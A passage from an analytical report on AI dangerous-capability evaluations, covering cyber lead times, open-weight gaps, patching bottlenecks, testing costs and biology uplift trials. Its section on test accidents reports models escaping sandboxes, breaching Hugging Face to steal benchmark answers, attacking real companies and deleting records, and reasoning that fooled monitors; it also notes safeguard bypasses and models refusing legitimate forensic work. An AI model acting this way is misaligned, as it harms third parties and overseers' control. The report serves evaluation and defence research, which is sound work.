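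A good forecast can come before the capability does, making the detection lag negative. According to Toner, better forecasting can lengthen the buffer, as can short delays in releasing models openly. For example, OpenAI warned in the documentation for its Deep Research system that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner considered this forecast clear enough to justify starting on countermeasures, such as stockpiling protective equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

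People can use some capabilities almost as soon as a model is released. Anyone can write a legal claim with a new public chatbot on its first day, so the courts get advance notice only if somebody tests the model before release or predicts what people will do with it.

### What people can do with the time

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, sort preparations by when they interrupt a harm. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI harder or more costly, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage after it succeeds. In their running example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up access to secret files. The company can hide its staff's contact details (avoidance), train them to recognise such emails (defence), and keep some false documents on its servers to mislead a thief (remedy).

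Suggested measures for dealing with attacks on power or water systems include better intrusion detection, AI-assisted defence, and spare equipment with plans for rapid repair. For elections, they include checks that social media users are human, public awareness campaigns and, in extreme cases, a rerun of the vote.

Some of these measures still work after a late warning. A government can compensate victims or rerun an election without having planned to. Spare equipment is also a remedy, but an electricity company has to buy it before the attack.

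The preparedness cost of a miss depends on what people would have done with more lead time, so it doesn't rise steadily with the delay. Suppose a hospital needs three months to replace a vulnerable computer system and would have a six-month buffer if the warning came on time. If detection lags by up to three months, the hospital can still finish in time. A five-month lag leaves it exposed for two months, and each further month of lag adds another month of exposure.

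The hospital loses nothing from a late warning if it couldn't have afforded a new system however early it heard, or if its managers would have ignored the warning. Any attack would still do harm, but an earlier warning would not have prevented it.

### How long the buffer lasts in cybersecurity

Researchers have measured the buffer for hacking by comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, with closed models released earlier. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the buffer at 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025.

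The strongest open-weight model in the July study was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's.

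Later measurements don't show the gap continuing to shrink. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, with closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported tests of a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, on three new simulated networks with stronger security, and concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

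| Open-weight model | Closed models it matched | Gap | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | Best of their time | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Best of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months, by release dates | AISI |

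The gap for general AI ability looks similar or a little shorter. Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. An attacker can choose the better model, so the shorter gap matters more for defence.

The length of the buffer also depends on how well a model has to perform. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the joint test of Moonshot's earlier model, released on 16 July. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network attack, in one of ten attempts. It was released only 100 days after Claude Mythos Preview, the first closed model to complete the attack. But Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate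 test on 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

If Kimi K3 really succeeds one time in ten, 22 independent attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success, which may be good enough for an attacker who needs only one. But the buffer had not yet run out for anyone who needed the model to work reliably.

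AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them, so the true gap may be shorter. A better scaffold can also remove the buffer altogether. Aspen Digital, a policy group, describes how the security researcher Niels Provos used one to reproduce some of Mythos Preview's findings with older models already on sale. Toner had warned that a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

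### When the test is further behind than the attackers

AISI's time horizons allow a rough estimate of how long a detection lag can be. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models' horizon for hacking was about 2 hours, and with 50 million it was 14. Fourteen hours is seven times two, and log₂(7) is about 2.8, so the small-budget result was 2.8 doublings too low. AISI estimated in February that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. An evaluator who kept the small budget would therefore see a 14-hour horizon only after another

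2.8 × 4.7 ≈ 13 months.

With a buffer of 4 to 7 months and a lag of 13 months, the lead time is negative, and anyone relying on that test would learn of the capability 6 to 9 months after attackers could download it. This estimate is only arithmetic on AISI's figures, and AISI has not published it.

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time of the small-budget result | Detection lag | Lead time with a 4-month buffer | Lead time with a 7-month buffer |
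|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 22 months | −18 | −15 |
| 4.7 months | 13 months | −9 | −6 |
| 4.2 months | 12 months | −8 | −5 |
| 2.9 months | 8 months | −4 | −1 |

A faster trend shortens the lag because the small-budget result catches up sooner. The shorter lag doesn't make defenders safer, since the next, more dangerous capability also arrives sooner.

The same arithmetic gives the largest error that still leaves some lead time. At 4.7 months per doubling, a four-month buffer covers 0.85 doublings and a seven-month buffer covers 1.5. A test therefore leaves no lead time if it understates the horizon by a factor of more than about 1.8 with the shorter buffer, or 2.8 with the longer one. AISI's test with a small budget understated it by a factor of seven.

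These figures assume that the small-budget trend continues at a steady rate, although Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above it. They also apply only to the 14-hour level, which is an extrapolation. The horizon has grown faster on the large budget than on the small one, so the error has been growing, and the lag for later capabilities would be longer than 13 months. A horizon measured on exercises without active defenders is also weak evidence of when real attacks become possible.

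The estimate's most important assumption is that nobody runs a better test. AISI ran one and published the result in July, so its readers did not have to wait 13 months. Only people who kept relying on the weaker test would have waited that long.

AISI used the same small token cap when it measured the buffer on short hacking tasks, though it allowed 100 million tokens on the simulated networks. The small cap seems to have hidden some of what both open-weight and closed models could do without changing the gap between them. When AISI repeated the short tasks with 50 million tokens, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

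### An early warning in April 2026

More lead time helps only if people use it. Claude Mythos Preview is a good case for checking whether they do, because Anthropic announced the model and its cyber capability on 7 April, before most people could use it. Anthropic expected other developers to match the model eventually. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, call it the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish without human help in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

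Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, rather than releasing it to the public, so that they could find and repair flaws before criminals had anything similar. According to Just Security, the programme included 40 organisations in addition to its 11 founding partners, which included Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic provided $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The bank JPMorgan Chase was also a member, the Council on Foreign Relations reports.

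Others could check the warning about Claude Mythos Preview. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI declined to say whether the model could break into a well-defended network, because nobody was defending the simulated one. It recommended basic measures such as installing security updates, controlling who has access to what, and keeping thorough logs, which most organisations could start on without access to the model.

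It was hard to predict how much time defenders would have. The Council on Foreign Relations cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic. Within a month, GPT-5.5 had completed the same attack in two of ten attempts, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. Defenders still had some of that head start, because GPT-5.5 was a closed model whose developer could block misuse. By late September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that comparable models had arrived with GLM-5.3, which anyone could download. In their simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

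Glasswing's members used the months in between to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. This is strong evidence that some institutions act on a warning, though most members were large technology companies with skilled security staff and free access to the model.

### What governments did

The American government took longer to respond. On 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of new models for up to 30 days before release. The order also directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to speed up the protection of federal networks and to help local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get security tools. Aspen Digital gives a detailed account of the government's response up to the summer.

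Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted exports of two newer Anthropic models because of a reported way around their safeguards. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June. On 14 July, the administration announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate the handling of software flaws. That was more than three months after the Mythos announcement and two days before Moonshot released Kimi K3.

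CISA gave security teams a usable directive that ranks flaws by how exposed the affected system is, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, how easily they can automate the attack, and how much damage it would do. But Aspen Digital complains that the overall response favoured restricting models over helping defenders, who need both tools and people able to judge the results. When the AI repository Hugging Face investigated a break-in that July, commercial models refused to help with the forensic work, so its staff turned to GLM-5.2.

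On 22 June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told company boards to act within months rather than years. The next day, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion across the industry about how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. Better evaluations could reduce the confusion over measurement but would do little about the infighting.

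### More flaws than anyone can fix

Finding a software flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. According to Aspen Digital, Glasswing's early scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects turned up 23,019 possible flaws. People confirmed 1,587 of them as real and serious, and Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about an estimated 530. By 22 May the maintainers had fixed 75. Several asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

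The maintainers had fixed about 14% of the flaws reported to them. That share may understate how many they could fix, because some reports were probably recent. The figures cover only open-source projects, so they exclude fixes Glasswing's members made to their own products.

If maintainers fixed all 75 flaws in the May count during the month and a half after the announcement, they fixed about 50 a month. A warning one month later would then have meant roughly 50 fewer repairs by 22 May. The harm from leaving those 50 flaws unfixed could be small or very large, depending on which flaws they were and whether attackers found them. At this pace, giving maintainers more staff might protect more people than giving them another month's notice.

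An earlier warning is more useful if somebody uses the extra time to remove the bottleneck. With six months' notice, a government or a large software company could have paid for more maintainers before the reports arrived, but the reports came first. Delays were growing elsewhere too. Aspen Digital cites figures showing that the median time to completely repair flaws that attackers are known to exploit rose from 32 days to 43. By another measure, attackers take less than a day on average to start exploiting a newly disclosed flaw.

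### When a warning helps attackers too

When a flaw is disclosed, attackers as well as defenders learn where to look. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a run of critical disclosures that defenders had to deal with in October 2026, which came to be called "Black October". One of them, PHP2Shell, concerned PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were strained, which Lambert took as a sign that the system was working.

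A website owner who hears of a serious flaw before installing a fix can temporarily limit access to the site. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, this is avoidance, because it makes the flaw harder for attackers to reach. This is drastic, but the owner can do it at once without waiting for anyone else.

A published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this with Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Mozilla publishes fixes to the browser's code some time before users receive them in an update. The AI model GLM-5.3 identified the flaws from the published fixes and built working attacks on six recent releases, using about $1,000 of computation. An attacker could have used them to steal files and saved passwords from a user who merely loaded the attacker's web page.

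For these attacks, the relevant lead time is the gap between publishing a repair and shipping the update, which can be far shorter than the months by which open-weight models trail closed ones. Mozilla could shorten that gap by shipping updates sooner. A capability test that missed models' ability to carry out these attacks would deprive Mozilla of a useful warning.

### Whether the head start mattered

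Shortly before the October disclosures, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview for anyone to download. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. If Lambert is right, the buffer Anthropic created was worth less than it seemed, and losing part of it to a missed capability would have mattered less too. Epoch AI describes a similar argument from sceptics, who pointed out that GPT-5.5 rivalled Mythos Preview on many tests and launched without causing a catastrophe.

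Neither observation settles what would have happened if an open-weight Mythos had been released in April 2026, and there is no way to test it. GPT-5.5's public version had safeguards. GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent months looking for flaws, so the quiet that followed may be a result of that head start.

Lambert revisited the question at the end of October, after the disclosures. He largely kept to his view, though nervously, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry handles software. He also noted that a flaw is only one part of an attack. A criminal using the Firefox attack, for example, would still have to get people to visit the right web page. Such steps reduce the harm from a late warning but don't remove it.

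Attackers had begun to use AI by then. Aspen Digital reports that in May, Google's threat researchers stopped an attack based on a previously unknown flaw, which they believed the attacker had exploited with AI's help. In July, the security firm Sysdig reported what it judged to be the first ransomware attack run by an AI agent from start to finish. The agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds when it ran into difficulty.

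### Do people stop listening?

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht worries that people will learn to ignore evaluations if developers publish alarming results, release the models anyway, and nothing terrible happens. Opponents of regulation can then cite these episodes the next time evaluators raise an alarm. Leicht reasons that if OpenAI's o1, for example, causes no substantial damage, people will remember that evaluators were worried about it and discount their later concerns.

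He sees two readings of such results. If the current model is dangerous, evaluators should demand that its developer hold it back. If the result matters mainly as a sign of where AI is heading, they should say so and avoid dramatic claims about the present. Evaluators who do neither lose credibility under both readings. He also thinks evaluators gain publicity from frightening results, because a headline about what a model "could" do is almost as good when the model does it 1% of the time as when it does it half the time.

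The reaction to Mythos fits part of this account. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, said in April that the model would be "an actual disaster" in criminal hands. When no disaster came, Lambert cited the remark as an example of exaggeration. But it is less clear that people responsible for security stopped acting, because the Five Eyes warning, the CISA directive and the clearinghouse all came after GPT-5.5 had launched without a catastrophe. Leicht's argument is mostly about whether results affect a developer's decision to release a model, and in this case they did.

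They also seem to have affected Chinese developers, who had strong commercial reasons to publish quickly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk. Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

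It is unclear how much either step achieved. Fasano and colleagues easily bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards, and AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks. The cuts may have made Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable, but they did not keep a dangerous level of ability from the public. Z.ai's delay gave defenders a little more time, whatever its effect on the model.

People seem most likely to act on a warning when it includes something they can do themselves. Glasswing's members received a tool and a reason to use it on their own code. A hospital or water company that receives only a general warning that AI will soon transform cyberattacks has to work out what to change, and it may have neither the staff nor the money. Leicht proposes that evaluations end with a plain recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to a release without limits. For organisations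 that have no say over releases, the equivalent would be advice on what to repair, with a deadline based on how soon an open-weight model is likely to catch up.

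## What testing costs: money, accidents and false alarms

Detecting capabilities sooner requires bigger and more realistic tests, which cost money and take up the time of people with rare skills. These tests can also damage other people's systems, and some cause alarm about dangers that don't exist or haven't arrived yet.

### From ten dollars to twenty thousand

A single attempt at a hacking task is cheap. In AISI's March study, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular's 1,000-turn attempts cost under $1 on the easier challenges, up to $20 on most of the hard ones and close to $100 on a few.

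Costs add up because evaluators need many tasks and many attempts at each. At $10 an attempt, trying each of AISI's 78 hacking tasks ten times would cost about $7,800 for one model with one scaffold. Ruling out a success rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 straight failures, so an evaluator would spend $30,000 on a single task and learn nothing about other scaffolds. The actual cost would probably be higher, since a failed attempt tends to use up its whole budget.

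Irregular suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If ten attempts at $10 each produce two successes, each success costs $50. With a small token budget, almost no attempts succeed, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. A test that stops too soon therefore overstates the cost of an attack.

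Ordinary benchmarks can also be expensive. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass over SWE-bench Verified, the cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, costs several hundred dollars. A version with images costs over $2,200 with the most expensive of three leading models. Anyone who adjusts a scaffold and reruns the benchmark dozens of times pays this for every run. The paper proposes predicting the outcome of an attempt from its early part and stopping the attempt at that point. On three benchmarks, this saved many tokens and left scores and rankings nearly unchanged. The method may be less suitable for finding missed capabilities, because it could stop a rare attempt that would have succeeded late.

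*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average price of running SWE-bench Verified had stayed roughly constant, but that some models cost thousands of dollars to test. It argues that high prices shut out academic and independent testers and have led to the rise of private testing firms such as Artificial Analysis.

### Why longer tasks cost more

Tasks that would take a skilled person longer have more steps, so agents need more tokens to complete them. AISI found this even when looking only at the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task, which suggests that the increase comes mainly from the work itself rather than from wasteful agents.

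AISI's exponent of 0.7 to 1.0 implies that a task twice as long needs 2 to 2.7 times as many tokens. If the time horizon for hacking keeps doubling every 4.7 months, the longest tasks that models can do would become about six times longer in a year, and testing the same number of these tasks would take 6 to 13 times as many tokens. Falling token prices would offset part of the added cost.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, reports what some long tasks cost to run. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code, almost perfectly in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. An attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days and cost $2,600.

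The first MirrorCode experiments allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, with three attempts at each of 30 tasks. If those 90 attempts cost between $251 and $2,600 each, testing one model would cost between $23,000 and $234,000. The seven-day limit would still have cut off the 19-day attempt.

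The C compiler trial cost about twenty times as much as the iPhone app experiment. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that worked for two weeks, reading 2 billion tokens and writing 140 million, for just under $20,000. That is about $9 per million tokens. AISI's average of $10 per attempt works out at 20 cents per million if its attempts used the whole 50-million-token limit. At Carlini's rate, an attempt of that length would cost nearly $470. The choice of model and the way companies charge for text that a model rereads probably explain much of the difference, so AISI's $10 is a poor guide to the price of other tests.

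Carlini estimates that producing the compiler without AI would have cost far more than $20,000. But that figure doesn't include Carlini's own time, most of which went into designing the tests and feedback that kept the agents on track.

### Paying for people

Measuring a model's time horizon requires knowing how long each task takes a skilled human, and the surest way to find out is to pay one to do it. The 1,320 tasks in OpenAI's GDPval took professionals an average of 7 hours each, or about 9,240 hours in all. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, that would cost $924,000, not including grading. Epoch AI's estimate for gotree is very wide, at 2 to 17 weeks, but narrowing it would mean paying an engineer for weeks of work on a single task.

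Hard hacking tests also need flaws that a model can't have read about. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that the testing company EquiStamp was asked for a harder version of a popular benchmark, built on serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying flaws on a market where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. The test would lose its value once the software's makers published fixes, because later models could learn the answers from them.

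METR (2026) puts the price of a laboratory trial with 153 novice volunteers at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in the summer of 2025, and it took four people's full attention for over a year. By METR's figures, the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving problems in virus research, cost about $0.4 million to build. Also by its figures, LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million.

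An evaluator can spread the cost of a benchmark by rerunning it on every new model, but METR points out that models now beat most biology benchmarks within months, after which high scores no longer help to rule out danger. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so giving the participants another model to use adds little to the total. METR thinks the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of people who can organise them.

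### Days instead of weeks

Some testers told Axios that they used to get weeks to study a model before release and now get days. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and reach its usage limit before they finish.

An attempt that takes 19 days can't finish in a window of a few days, however much the evaluator spends. Running many shorter attempts at once would use the window better, but access limits restrict that too. Short windows therefore lead evaluators back to small budgets, with which tests miss capabilities.

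Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". That puts testers in a weak position to demand another month.

Trials with human volunteers are much too slow for release schedules. While Active Site's trial was running, the developers of the models it tested and their competitors released four new frontier models. METR proposes using benchmarks for each release and running trials about twice a year to check how well the benchmarks predict real effects. It accepts that this works only if a developer can still tighten safeguards after release. The approach is therefore unsuitable for open-weight models, and for any model that could do intolerable harm before the next trial.

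### Accidents during tests

In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face found and stopped an AI agent that had broken into the company's systems. They reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had broken in during a test.

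OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of models including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal prototype (OpenAI, 2026). To see the most they could do, it switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The test environment gave the models no direct internet access, but they could install software through an approved channel. They found a previously unknown flaw in that channel and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions and broke in to get them.

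OpenAI tightened its controls, which slowed its research. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in late August that the company was still pausing some model work and delaying the release of Astra. OpenAI also conceded that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

Shortly after the disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported what Anthropic found when it searched its own records. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four occurred in exercises built by the same outside company. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

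In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

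Anthropic first described the incidents it had found as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. It later concluded that the models had been biased towards reading the evidence that way, and reckless in pursuing the task. In reruns, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking even when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

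Such accidents seem to be rare. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet. It found incidents involving six runs, or about one in 23,500, but missed the fourth incident. A later search of 481 million transcripts, most of them from other kinds of work, found nothing else as serious. At this rate, an accident is unlikely to occur in a few practice runs, but a developer that tests on this scale will still have some.

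AISI had a different kind of accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in one of AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which AISI had deliberately let it access. Accidents can also delay the discovery of capabilities. While AISI's highest-risk cyber evaluations are on hold, AISI can't use them to measure the abilities they were built to test.

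### Designing safer tests

Evaluators should check from inside the test environment that it is cut off from the outside, because the instructions in Anthropic's exercises were wrong. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened with proper isolation. But checking the settings wouldn't have been enough at OpenAI, where the models got out through a flaw nobody knew about. Evaluators also need to watch the agents while they work and be able to stop them.

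Monitors' success depends on what they look at. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch behaviour like that in its incidents. Another set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated.

Clearer instructions cost almost nothing. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 case with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An agent should also have an easy way to give up, which the early Opus 4.6 lacked. Instructions aren't enough on their own. In a replica with no solution inside the permitted area, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30%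 of the time.

Designers can also reduce an agent's incentive to break out of the test environment. If a benchmark's answers are on a server the agent could reach by hacking, stealing them may be the best way to get a high score. Doing so would also invalidate the test, because the score would no longer measure how well the agent solves the tasks.

Switching off the safeguards is harder to avoid, because testing a model that refuses to hack shows little about what a criminal could get from it. The test environment therefore has to provide the protection. Larger budgets make this harder by giving an agent more time to find a way out. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, and OpenAI's models spent a substantial amount of computation on reaching the internet.

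After the breach, OpenAI began restricting network access, running automated security tests and monitoring models' reasoning more closely, according to its technical report. Anthropic now sets requirements for outside companies that test its unreleased models without safeguards. These precautions are sensible, but small testing groups may find them hard to afford. Using real targets to save money would be worse. One AI company told EquiStamp's Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would have saved the cost of buying flaws but put other people's systems at risk.

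### How benchmarks overstate ability

Tests can also overstate a model's ability. Kapoor and colleagues argue that if designers can specify a task precisely enough to grade it automatically, developers can train models on tasks just like it. Some benchmark platforms are also used for training. A model can then do well on new questions of a familiar type without being much better at the real work. Training for the score can even make a model less useful. For example, always guessing helps on a multiple-choice medical exam but can harm a patient.

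Leaked answers are another cause of false alarms. Nearly all the programs in *MirrorCode* are public, so models have probably seen their source code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorised code and found that models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed to rebuild some that did. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

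Real work is also messier than a test. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that many biology benchmarks use images and charts that scientists selected for publication, whereas everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested agents on 20 decisions from real laboratory records, giving them the evidence available at the time and asking them to choose the next step. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

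But a one-sentence hint was enough to show that the agents had the relevant knowledge. So the low score might understate what they could do for a biologist who knows which hint to give, even if it fairly measures how they work alone.

The objection that success at hacking a simulated network proves little about real companies was fair before July 2026, but it is now weaker. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face breach that the abilities measured in such tests carry over to real systems. However, Hugging Face's defenders detected and stopped the agent, and simulations without defenders can't test for that.

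### A laboratory trial with surprising results

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. People worried that such a model could coach a beginner through the lab work needed to make a dangerous virus.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested beginners on computer-based biology problems, some for up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The 4.16 figure makes the gain sound larger than it was, because accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%, according to the blog post *Novice Uplift?*.

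*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that Active Site ran in a real laboratory. Researchers randomly assigned 77 beginners to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most participants were undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions to work out and perform five tasks, using harmless materials. Three of the tasks were core steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI models had their safety filters switched off. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

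| Share of participants who succeeded | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, forecast | 27% | 12% |
| All three core tasks, result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

Subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate, but four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. The group with AI still got further on nearly all the smaller steps. Pooling the five tasks gave a best estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible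 range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A video can show how healthy cells look or how to handle a sample, which is hard to learn from text. Heavier AI use didn't predict greater success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check this.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often did better alone than the beginners did with their help, so the benchmarks may have been right about the models. The false alarm came from treating a model's score as a measure of what a beginner could do with it in a laboratory, which was a mistake even where the model's capability was real.

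The trial doesn't prove that AI was harmless, either. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. METR adds that the trial covers only one kind of danger, beginners doing standard laboratory work, and that a trial of experts designing something new would be much harder to run.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution. The team, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI. On the DNA task, 60 participants in the AI group had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt,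 and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

Choosing the pieces requires no laboratory skill, and the models had often given bad advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer poorly written questions better, so a trial today might find a larger effect. The forecasts were too high for mid-2025, but the trial used models that are now more than a year old, so it does not prove that beginners have little to gain from current ones.

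### What false alarms cost

A false alarm can lead a developer to restrict a model more than necessary. Biology filters sometimes refuse legitimate scientific questions, and METR expects those refusals to matter more as models become more useful to scientists. Safeguards against hacking can also block legitimate work, as the investigators at Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to help them. It is less clear how much the filters of 2025 held people back, since 89.6% of Zhang and colleagues' participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information.

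METR estimates that recent filters for dangerous weapons information took teams of engineers months to develop. Most of that work is wasted if the danger never comes. If it comes a year later than feared, developers have done the work early, but they have a filter tested in real use. METR therefore wants developers to build safeguards before trials show an urgent need for them. Rodriguez and colleagues' results suggest that the 2025 biology alarm may have been early rather than wrong.

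Needless preparation is also less wasteful when it has other uses. A hospital that installs security updates because of an exaggerated report about AI is still safer from ordinary criminals, and a government can use stockpiled masks in a natural epidemic. But a student who gives up a career because a benchmark seems to show that AI will take it over gets little in return, as does a ministry that spends its retraining budget on the wrong workers.

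Lost trust is harder to measure in money. According to METR, beginners' results in one laboratory led several people to lower their estimates of biological risk. That is a healthy response to new evidence, but Leicht described the danger that people will generalise from one false alarm and discount the next one too.

### An alarm that critics doubted

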